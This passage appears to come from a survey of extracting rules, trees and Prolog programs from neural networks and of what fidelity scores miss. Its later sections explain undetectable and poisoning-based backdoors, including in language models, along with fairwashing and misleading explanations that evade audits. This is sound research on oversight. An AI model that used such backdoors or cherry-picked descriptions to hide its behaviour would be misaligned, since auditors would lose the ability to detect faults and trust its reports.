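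4. It removes the positive examples that the clause covers and starts a new clause for the rest.

Suppose a network has classified eight scenes of coloured blocks.

| Scene | Blocks | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | green on blue | yes |
| 2 | green on blue, with red beside them | yes |
| 3 | red on green, green on blue | yes |
| 4 | one yellow block | yes |
| 5 | blue on green | no |
| 6 | green beside blue | no |
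| 7 | green on red, with blue beside them | no |
| 8 | red on blue, with green beside them | no |

FOIL scores conditions by information gain. A simpler score is enough here: the number of "yes" scenes a clause covers, multiplied by their share of all the scenes it covers. The table shows some of the clauses the search considers.

| Conditions | "Yes" scenes covered | "No" scenes covered | Score |
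|---|---|---|---|
| X is green | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| X is yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X is on Y | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| X is on Y, Y is green | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X is on Y, X is green | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |
| X is on Y, X is green, Z is blue | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |
| X is on Y, X is green, Y is blue | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The search first picks "X is on Y", then "X is green", then "Y is blue". The condition "Z is blue" doesn't help because Z can be any block, including the blue one at the side of scene 7. After removing scenes 1 to 3, the search covers scene 4 with the single condition "X is yellow". The complete program accepts a scene if a green block is on a blue one or any block is yellow.

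The second clause is based on a single example, and the network may have accepted scene 4 because it contains only one block. Ordinary ILP can only use the examples it is given, but an extraction method can query the network about a single red block. The search can also go wrong because it never reconsiders a condition. Shakerin and Gupta note that FOIL can therefore miss the best clauses, and that it often produces many clauses that each cover only a few examples.

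Another ILP system, Aleph, starts from one positive example and lists everything that is true of it. For scene 3, the list has five conditions: the colours of the three blocks and the two "on" relations. Aleph then looks for a subset of these conditions that covers many positive examples and few negative ones. Five conditions have only 32 subsets, so the search is small.

### Clauses that say more than the answers

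In the running example, a single first-order clause can replace the formula ab ∨ ac ∨ bc:

```
yes :- true(X), true(Y), different(X, Y).
```

With 20 inputs, the same clause would replace a formula with 190 terms. But the clause applies to any number of inputs, while the network has only three. The rule "yes if more than half of the inputs are true" gives the same answers as the clause for three inputs, but for five inputs the two differ on the 10 of 32 rows in which exactly two inputs are true.

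The network's eight answers fit both rules, and there are no further inputs to query, so the choice between the rules depends on the search and its predicates. If the background knowledge includes "different" but nothing that counts, the search can find only the first rule. Neither rule is evidence of what a network with five inputs would have learned from similar training. If a network accepts inputs of different sizes, such as scenes with any number of blocks, queries about larger inputs can distinguish between the two rules.

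### Three ways to obtain examples

In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) introduced RICE, which looks for inputs near a change of output. They trained a network to decide whether a car should stop or go, given the colour of a traffic light and the distance to it. For each colour, RICE queried the network at every metre from 0 to 100 and kept the answers at both ends of the range and on either side of each change. This reduced 303 answers to 12 examples. For amber lights, the network's output was "stop" at 9 metres and "go" at 79, the opposite of the rule behind the training data, so the examples captured the network's mistakes as well as its correct behaviour.

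RICE then searches for a logic program that reproduces the examples, trying simpler programs first. The search could not handle all the inputs at once, so Paçacı and colleagues gave it only the four examples for red lights. It found the program "stop if the distance is less than 60 metres, otherwise go". When they translated this program into clauses and English, they accidentally swapped the two outputs, so in the English version the car drives through nearby red lights.

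The user names the inputs for RICE, its programming language supplies the "less than" comparison, and the constants come from the examples. This program contains no relations between objects, and a decision tree with one test could replace it.

LIME-Aleph, by contrast, learns relations, but it explains the network's answer for only one image at a time. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) tests it on images of coloured squares in a grid.

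1. A method called LIME hides parts of the image, records how the network's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to find the most important parts.
2. The program names the colours of these parts and lists the spatial relations between them, such as "left of" and "on".
3. For each relation, it swaps the two parts and queries the network on the new image. The image becomes a positive example if the network's output is at least 0.8 and a negative one otherwise.
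4. Aleph learns clauses from these examples.

The predicates come from a fixed pool of colour names and six spatial relations. LIME-Aleph found the correct rule from seven examples for a network trained to detect a green square to the left of a blue one. A second network recognised towers, which had a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square above it in either order. For one tower, LIME-Aleph's rule required only that the cyan square be on top of another square, and it misclassified 2 of the 11 examples. When LIME-Aleph considered one more part of the image, the rule required a cyan square above a blue one.

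Both rules are true of every tower but also of many other scenes. One reason is that swapping parts never removes a square. All the examples contained a green square, so they could not show that a tower needs one.

Shakerin and Gupta's own method, SHAP-FOLD, learns default rules with exceptions. They give the example that birds normally fly but penguins don't:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).
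abnormal(X) :- penguin(X).
```

Prolog treats "not abnormal(X)" as true if it cannot prove that X is abnormal. The program therefore concludes that a bird flies unless it can prove that the bird is a penguin. Horn rules cannot express this because all their conditions are positive.

SHAP-FOLD uses Shapley values, which measure how much each feature value raised or lowered a model's output for a particular example. It finds the combination of feature values with the highest total Shapley value over the positive examples and makes that combination a rule. If the rule also covers many negative examples, SHAP-FOLD swaps the positive and negative examples and runs again to find the exceptions. One rule it learned from a data set about cars was that a car with high safety is acceptable unless it seats only two people or has high maintenance costs. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain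 Statistical Learning Models* (2019) describes a similar method that learns from LIME's explanations.

On data about a chess endgame, SHAP-FOLD found three clauses in 8 seconds, while Aleph took 836 seconds and produced 283. Both programs were 95% accurate. Shakerin and Gupta tested SHAP-FOLD on ensembles of decision trees, for which Shapley values are quick to compute, and not on neural networks. They also measured accuracy rather than fidelity. The predicates are the columns of the data table, with numbers divided into intervals. There are no relations between objects, so the variable X always refers to a single row, and propositional rules with exceptions could express everything these rules do.

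### Prolog programs for control policies

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, extracts Prolog programs from control policies in three stages.

1. Extraction queries the network for its preferred action in every state that the environment can reach. If there are too many states, it collects them with DAgger instead.
2. Induction uses a search like FOIL's to build an ordered list of clauses, which it writes as a Prolog program. The first clause whose conditions hold determines the action, and the last clause has no conditions, so there is always an action.
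3. Expansion tries adding, reordering and removing clauses, and keeps a change only if it increases the return.

The first two stages imitate the network, but the third ignores the network and considers only the return.

Garrido-Merchán tested imitation alone on DoorKey, a task in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. He trained 15 networks on a grid of 8 × 8 squares and extracted a program from each. One of the programs has the following rules, in order:

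1. If there is a path to the goal, follow it.
2. If facing the key, pick it up.
3. If facing the door and carrying the key, open the door.
4. If facing the door, open it.
5. If there is a path to the key, follow it.
6. If there is a path to the door, follow it.
7. If the way ahead is blocked, turn right.
8. Otherwise, try to open whatever is ahead.

Because the program is short, a reader can find faults in it. Rule 3 is unnecessary, since rule 4 does the same with fewer conditions. Rule 4 also comes too early, so an agent that faces the locked door without the key will keep trying to open it and never reach rule 5.

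Garrido-Merchán tested the programs on two grid sizes that were not used to extract them, and compared them with decision trees that copied the same networks. Some trees used the same kind of information as the programs, such as the direction of the path to the key. Others used the coordinates of the agent and the objects. The table gives the average return over the middle half of the 15 runs.

| Policy | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | Median size |
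|---|---|---|---|---|
| network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |
| Prolog program | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 clauses |
| CART tree, relations | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER tree, relations | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| CART tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

The coordinate trees failed on the new grids because a test such as "the agent is in column 5 or higher" means something different when the grid changes size. The trees that used relations transferred about as well as the Prolog programs, so the advantage came from the predicates and not from using a logic program. On the 8 × 8 grid, the relational trees also had higher fidelity to the network, about 98.7% compared with 90.7% for the programs.

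CartPole, the pole-balancing task, has no objects to relate, and its predicates are thresholds on four measurements, so the program is an ordered list of propositional rules. Its return was lower than those of the CART and VIPER trees in all 15 runs, by an average of 78.5 and 76.2 points respectively. The network's return was about 490. The program also did worse than both trees in all 15 runs of Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, but Garrido-Merchán counts this as a match because the differences were only about 15 points.

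He attributes these losses to the form of the program, because a tree can share one test among many leaves, while a list has to repeat it in every clause. Finer thresholds help but make the program longer. With one threshold per measurement, the CartPole program had nine clauses and scored about 210; with eleven, it had about 120 clauses and scored 480.

### What editing for return added

Garrido-Merchán tested the third stage only on KeyDoor, a smaller task of the same kind. It has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to calculate any policy's exact return. The best possible return is 0.812. He extracted programs from 15 fully trained networks and from 15 whose training he had stopped early. In the table, fidelity is how often the program chooses the network's preferred action, with each state weighted by how often the network would visit it if it always took that action.

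| Networks | Program | Return | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | after imitation | 0.812 | 95.0% |
| fully trained | after editing | 0.812 | 95.0% |
| stopped early | after imitation | 0.603 | 70.8% |
| stopped early | after editing | 0.812 | 68.5% |

For the fully trained networks, imitation alone produced the best possible program, and the third stage made no changes. For the networks stopped early, editing improved 10 of the 15 programs, using at most two edits each, and left the other five unchanged. After this stage, 14 of the 15 programs had the best possible return, and the other had a return of 0.811.

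Even before editing, the programs did better than the policies they had copied. Always taking the action preferred by a network whose training was stopped early earned only about 0.24 on average, while the programs imitating it earned 0.603. The short list of clauses could not reproduce all of the network's mistakes, so copying the network imperfectly improved the score. Choosing actions at random according to the network's probabilities worked better, earning about 0.71, and the edited programs beat that score in all 15 runs.

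A language model can also suggest the edits. In a small trial, Garrido-Merchán showed Anthropic's Claude three of the weaker programs. Claude found that an unnecessary condition on the rule for walking to the key left an agent stuck if it stood next to the door without the key. It proposed four new clauses, which all passed the test for a higher return and brought all three programs to the best possible return. The automatic search had needed to evaluate between 57 and 98 candidates per program to reach the same return.

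### A tighter bound on the difference in return

The worst-case bound from the section on control policies is useless for KeyDoor. With γ = 0.99 and the task's largest reward of 0.99, a 5% disagreement gives a bound of 990, but no two policies can differ by more than 198.

Garrido-Merchán replaces it with a certificate that takes into account how much each disagreement matters. Let A(s) be the advantage of the network's action in state s, which is the extra return the program would earn by taking that action once and then continuing as usual. Let d(s) be the share of the total discounted weight that falls on state s when the network's preferred actions control the agent. A result by Kakade and Langford from 2002 then gives

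network's return − program's return = Σ d(s)A(s) / (1 − γ).

States where the program and the network agree add nothing to the sum because the advantage there is zero. The certificate replaces each A(s) with its absolute value so gains and losses cannot cancel. The worst-case bound instead assumes every disagreement has the largest possible advantage, 198.

For example, suppose the program and the network disagree in two states that each have a weight of 0.01. In one state, both actions are equally good. In the other, the network's action would earn 0.02 more. The certificate is 0.01 × 0.02 / 0.01 = 0.02, which is also the actual loss. The worst-case bound is 0.02 × 198 / 0.01 = 396.

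For the fully trained networks, the certificate was typically about 13,700 times smaller than the worst-case bound. It averaged 0.073 and equalled the actual difference in return, which favoured the program. The certificate equals this difference whenever the program's action is at least as good as the network's in every state where their actions differ. For networks stopped early, before editing, the certificate averaged 0.739, about twice the actual difference of 0.366.

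However, calculating the certificate requires a complete description of the environment and the program's expected return from every state. Anyone with this information can calculate the difference in return directly. The separate terms of the sum are more useful, because they show which disagreements reduce the return the most.

### What the predicates leave out

A Horn envelope can lose fidelity because Horn rules cannot express every function of the features. A first-order program can also lose fidelity because its predicates do not describe everything the network responds to. Suppose the block network accepts a light green block on a blue block but rejects a dark green one. If the only predicate for both shades is "green", the two scenes have identical descriptions, and every program must give them the same answer. Before extracting anything, a user can check for this by grouping the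 queried inputs that have the same description and looking for groups in which the network's answers differ. No program can do better than giving the network's most common answer in each group.

Powerful predicates can hide how the network works. For DoorKey, Garrido-Merchán wrote a search that finds the shortest path to the key, the door or the goal. The clause "if there is a path to the goal, follow it" shows that the network's moves often match that path, but not how the network chooses them.

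Cropper and colleagues reported in 2021 that most ILP systems could not invent predicates, and that those that could usually needed a lot of guidance from the user. Garrido-Merchán's method cannot invent them either. He suggests that a language model could propose new predicates and clauses, and that the method could keep only those that pass the test for a higher return.

That test would not make the program more faithful. The edited KeyDoor programs incorrectly predict the preferred actions of the networks whose training was stopped early almost a third of the time.

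## What a high fidelity score leaves out

A fidelity score does not show which inputs the extracted model and the network disagree on, how closely they agree on inputs from another distribution, or whether a second extraction would produce the same model. These limitations apply to decision trees, graphs, programs and logic programs, and some remain even at 100% fidelity.

### Rare behaviour

By the earlier formula for a fixed model, an extractor needs about ln(20)/p, or 3/p, random queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs on a fraction p of inputs. If the behaviour occurs on one in a million inputs, the extractor needs about three million queries.

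Suppose a network has a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million. A test with 10,000 random inputs has a 1% chance of including such an input, and an extracted model that lacks the behaviour loses 0.0001 percentage points of fidelity. But if the network processes ten million inputs a day, the behaviour will occur about ten times a day.

Well-chosen queries can find some rare behaviours much sooner, as the search through hidden states did for the email network. This works only if the network's responses to earlier queries help locate the behaviour. Responses from the earlier function that accepts a single string of binary digits don't help, because it rejects every other string. For a string of 64 digits, random sampling would take about 5.5 × 10^19 queries, or 1.8 million years at a million queries per second.

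*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that models can have behaviours that no efficient choice of queries will reveal. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could add a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Testing the classifier on ordinary applications would not reveal the backdoor.

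Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. They prove that no polynomial-time program that queries both the original classifier and the altered one can find an input on which the two differ, except with negligible probability. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

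An efficient extraction method that uses only queries would therefore almost certainly produce the same tree from both classifiers, with the same measured fidelity. Even a proof that small changes to an input never change the tree's answer would not apply to the altered classifier, because the key holder can change that classifier's answer to any input by adjusting the input slightly.

A second result covers detectors that can also read the weights and the training data, but only for two training methods that begin by generating random features. The malicious trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices and random graphs are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same attack.

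Some backdoors are easier to reconstruct. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can plant a trigger only through the labels of training examples. If the network can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the trigger was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

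This result does not cover the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which enter through the weights or the random numbers. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers. An auditor can query the network on any input, but may not know which inputs to try.

### Inputs of a new kind

A network in use may also receive inputs unlike those in the fidelity test. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied how well simplified copies match a network on such inputs. They trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels, and tested whether the transformers could predict the correct closing bracket. They then simplified the attention mechanism and compared the predictions before and after.

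One simplification reduced the vectors a network uses for attention to as few as four dimensions. On strings with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so anyone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated the original.

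Another simplified version of the network attended only to the highest-scoring earlier symbol. It matched the original well on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where the original was about 75% accurate. The simplified version was slightly more accurate on that test, so using it to predict the original's accuracy would give too high a figure.

In a second experiment, the networks predicted the next character in Java functions. The simplified versions matched them less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The largest gaps appeared when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention component lowered agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

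Friedman and colleagues built these copies from the networks' internals, not from queries, and simplified only one component at a time. But trees and programs extracted by queries face a similar risk, because they are also selected for agreeing with the network on a particular set of inputs.

One possible cause is that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in familiar data and drops weaker ones that matter elsewhere. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example of a network that had learned one easy and one hard feature. The researchers kept only the directions in which its activations varied most. Two were enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

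Fidelity is easy to measure on a second distribution, because the network can label any input. Including inputs from that distribution in the extraction may also narrow the fidelity gap between the two. However, it is hard to predict which new inputs will matter.

### Different trees from the same network

Even if the model and the distribution stay the same, a new sample of queries can produce a different tree. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extracted trees with three levels of tests from random forests. They ran each extraction 100 times, starting from 1,000 new queries each time. They counted two trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same places, even if the thresholds differed.

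| Data | Most common tree, 1,000 queries | Most common tree, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| breast X-rays | 44% of runs | 100% of runs |
| cell nuclei from breast tissue | 11% of runs | 94% of runs |

Some of the differences between the trees mean little. The four most common trees for the cell data all began by testing either the radius or the perimeter of the nuclei, and for a round nucleus each determines the other. But a doctor who saw only one tree, which began with the radius, might wrongly conclude that the perimeter does not matter.

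The remedy is to keep adding queries until a repeat would probably select the same tree. Suppose the best tree's average loss is lower than a rival's by d, and that the difference between their losses on a single input has standard deviation σ. To choose between the two with 95% confidence, the number of queries must exceed

2 × 1.645² × σ²/d².

For example, suppose the loss is 1 when a tree disagrees with the network and 0 otherwise. If two trees disagree with the network on 5.0% and 5.2% of inputs, and with each other on 2%, then d is 0.002, σ² is about 0.02, and the formula gives roughly 27,000 queries. If the gap between the trees were ten times smaller, the formula would give 2.7 million. With many rivals, the program keeps the sum of the probabilities of choosing each one below 5%.

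Zhou and colleagues limited the number of queries to 100,000. That was enough for most three-level trees, but the remedy brought no visible improvement for seven-level trees on the cell data, because too many trees were almost equally good.

*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) introduced an earlier method that applies the same idea to each test in a tree. On simulated data, some tests needed about a million queries before all 100 repeats gave the same tree. The trees agreed with the random forest on about 95% of inputs, and this figure hardly changed as the limit rose from 10,000 to a million queries per test, so fidelity did not indicate whether a tree was reproducible. Similarly, Boix-Adserà's theorem shows that a few random inputs can be enough for a close match, but not that repeated extractions will give the same tree.

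Both studies used random forests, but their tests for reproducibility need only a model's outputs, so they also apply to neural networks. The tests do not cover the further variation from retraining the original model.

How much instability matters depends on what the tree is for. The 2018 paper points out that if a tree replaces the original model, it correctly explains its own predictions, even if its structure is partly due to chance. But a tree used to learn about the original model needs to be reproducible.

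Reproducibility alone is not enough. In the 2022 experiments, three-level trees were more stable when each feature was drawn independently. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual feature combinations this produces make candidate trees easier to tell apart, but those combinations may never occur in practice.

### Choosing the copy that looks best

The Rashomon effect occurs when many models perform about equally well but differ in structure. Vidal and Ferry, who trace the term to Breiman in 2001, see it as an opportunity to choose a simpler or fairer model. But if the model is supposed to describe another one, a company can use the same freedom to publish whichever description makes it look best.

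Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that searches for such descriptions. It produces rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules where the first matching rule decides. The program measures unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a "yes", and looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

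A larger β makes the list look fairer but lowers its fidelity, and λ controls its length. On census income data and Florida criminal records, the program found rule lists that closely matched unfair models but were considerably less unfair than those models.

An extracted model can have high fidelity and still hide a difference in how the network treats two groups. Suppose a network approves 60% of applicants in one group and 50% in another group of the same size. An extracted model that makes the same decisions, except that it approves another 10% of the second group, agrees with the network on 95% of applicants but approves 60% of both groups. If the second group makes up a tenth of the applicants, a 5% disagreement overall could change the answers for half of that group. Measuring fidelity separately for each group would expose both cases.

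*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such models can also rationalise decisions about people who were not in the data used to build them. A misleading description of one black-box model can even rationalise the decisions of another. The paper suggests measuring the range of unfairness among models with high fidelity. If the range is wide, any single one of them is poor evidence about the network.

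An extracted model can also give nearly the same answers as the network while using different features. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then described it with rules that mentioned only acceptable features correlated with race and gender. In a user study, participants who knew the legal field were much more willing to trust the model when shown such rules than when shown rules that revealed its use of race and gender.

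For example, if a postcode matches membership of a group in 98% of cases, the rule "refuse this postcode" has 98% fidelity to a network that refuses everyone in the group. An auditor can distinguish the rule from the network by changing only the group in a query and checking whether the network's answer changes. A random sample rarely includes cases where the postcode and group don't match.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a similar choice in explaining single decisions. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would also have secured it. Both statements may be true of the model, so confirming the first would not reveal the second. Auditors are therefore safer querying the model themselves than relying on its owner's description.

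### Same outputs, different mechanism

Two networks can give the same output on every input but compute it differently. The single unit of the running example and the ReLU network with two hidden units are such a pair, so a method that uses only their outputs can't distinguish them.

This matters for predicting how the network will respond to further training, but not for finding out what it will answer or whether it ever breaks a rule. In the toy example of subliminal learning, two networks started with equal useful outputs, and the same training moved those outputs in opposite directions.

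The mechanism also matters for questions about what a network represents or whether it plans ahead. For example, the program extracted for DoorKey searches for the shortest path, but the network may not. Answering such questions requires access to the weights or activations, and Friedman and colleagues show that simplified descriptions of these can also mislead.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

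*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues against using extracted explanations for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. An explanation that agrees with a network in 90% of cases is wrong about the network in the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are. An explanation that agreed in every case would make the network unnecessary.

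Cynthia Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start. She argues that such models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data has meaningful features. One of her examples is a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which predicts re-offending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts.

One reply is that the whole purpose of extraction can be to replace the network. On pole balancing, for instance, the tree that VIPER copied from a network did much better than a tree policy learned directly. But direct methods sometimes do better, as OMDT did on several small control problems. Rudin's advice to try a readable model first is therefore sound wherever that is practical. For tasks such as transcribing speech, no readable model comes close to the accuracy of neural networks.

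Another reply is that the two models can run side by side, so the user knows not to rely on the explanation for any input where they disagree. But the stated reason may be wrong even when they agree, as with the postcode.

The reply with the best practical support is that an imperfect copy can still reveal real faults. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trustee, which extracts decision trees from models that classify internet traffic. It trains in repeated rounds, much as DAgger does, then keeps only the branches that handle most of the traffic. To reduce instability, it repeats the extraction and selects the tree that agrees best with the others.

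The trees showed that several published models relied on shortcuts, features that separated the classes only because of how the researchers had collected the data. One neural network appeared to distinguish encrypted VPN traffic from other traffic very accurately. The tree extracted from it suggested that it relied on traces of how the traffic had been recorded, and those traces would not help it classify traffic recorded in another way.

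An auditor can check such a finding on the network itself by changing the suspicious values and seeing whether its answer changes. The language model's audit of stroke predictions allowed the same kind of check. Once a query confirms a fault, the fidelity of the tree that led to it no longer matters. But if a tree reveals no fault, the network may still have one that the tree failed to copy. Rudin's objection therefore applies mainly to using extracted models to justify decisions or declare a network safe, and much less to using them to find faults.

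### When a proof about the copy covers the network

A proof about an extracted model applies directly if that model replaces the network. VIPER's proof for toy Pong, for example, covers a game played by the repaired tree. If the network stays in use, the proof supports conclusions about it only when there is also a bound on how much the network and the extracted model differ.

For numerical outputs, the bound can be a maximum difference between the network's output and the program's. Under certain conditions, the acceleration program that NDPS extracted provably changes its output by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. If the network's output were always within 0.05 of the program's under those conditions, it would change by less than 0.59, because it could differ from the program's by up to 0.05 at each of the two steps.

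For labels, a bound on average disagreement gives a weaker result. Suppose the extracted model provably never breaks a rule. It then disagrees with the network on every input where the network breaks that rule. If the two disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the network breaks the rule on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution. Even at ε = 0.1%, the network could break the rule on 1,000 of every million inputs.

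A policy's errors can add up over an episode. If the extracted policy is provably safe but disagrees with the network on an average fraction ε of the states that the network visits, the probability of at least one disagreement in an episode of T steps is at most Tε. An episode without disagreements is safe because both policies take the same actions. For ε = 0.1% and T = 200, this guarantees only that at least 80% of the network's episodes are safe.

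Showing that the network never breaks the rule requires ruling out every disagreement that could matter. The solver that Shih and colleagues used can do this for some small binarized networks. But a solver looking for a disagreement in a classifier with the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues would have to forge a signature. Access to the weights would not make this easy, because signatures stay secure even when the method for checking them is public.

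### Provable programs in place of networks

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose avoiding this problem by replacing the network. A neural network would first learn a task. Other AI systems would then extract what it had learned as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a formal specification. People would run the code only if a small, trusted program could verify the proof. They would not need to trust the AI systems that wrote the code and the proof, because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one.

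This plan avoids the transfer problem and is consistent with Rudin's point that a good enough copy makes the network unnecessary. It would also remove many backdoors, since a trigger that never comes up during extraction would not end up in the code. The code does not have to match the network exactly, as long as it meets the specification and performs well enough.

The main uncertainty is whether suitable code exists for the tasks that most need large networks. The successful cases described so far involve small problems, and even there the programs often performed worse than the networks. The racing programs, for example, were slower. The Python program for Breakout was exact, but it came from a network that had not been trained on data. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to make extraction and proof much easier, but these results do not yet show that their plan works for large trained networks.

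Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. The rule for toy Pong was easy to write as a formula, but even the proof for pole balancing needed simplified physics. Proving that a program gives safe medical advice would require a formal definition of harm and a reliable model of how patients respond to treatment.
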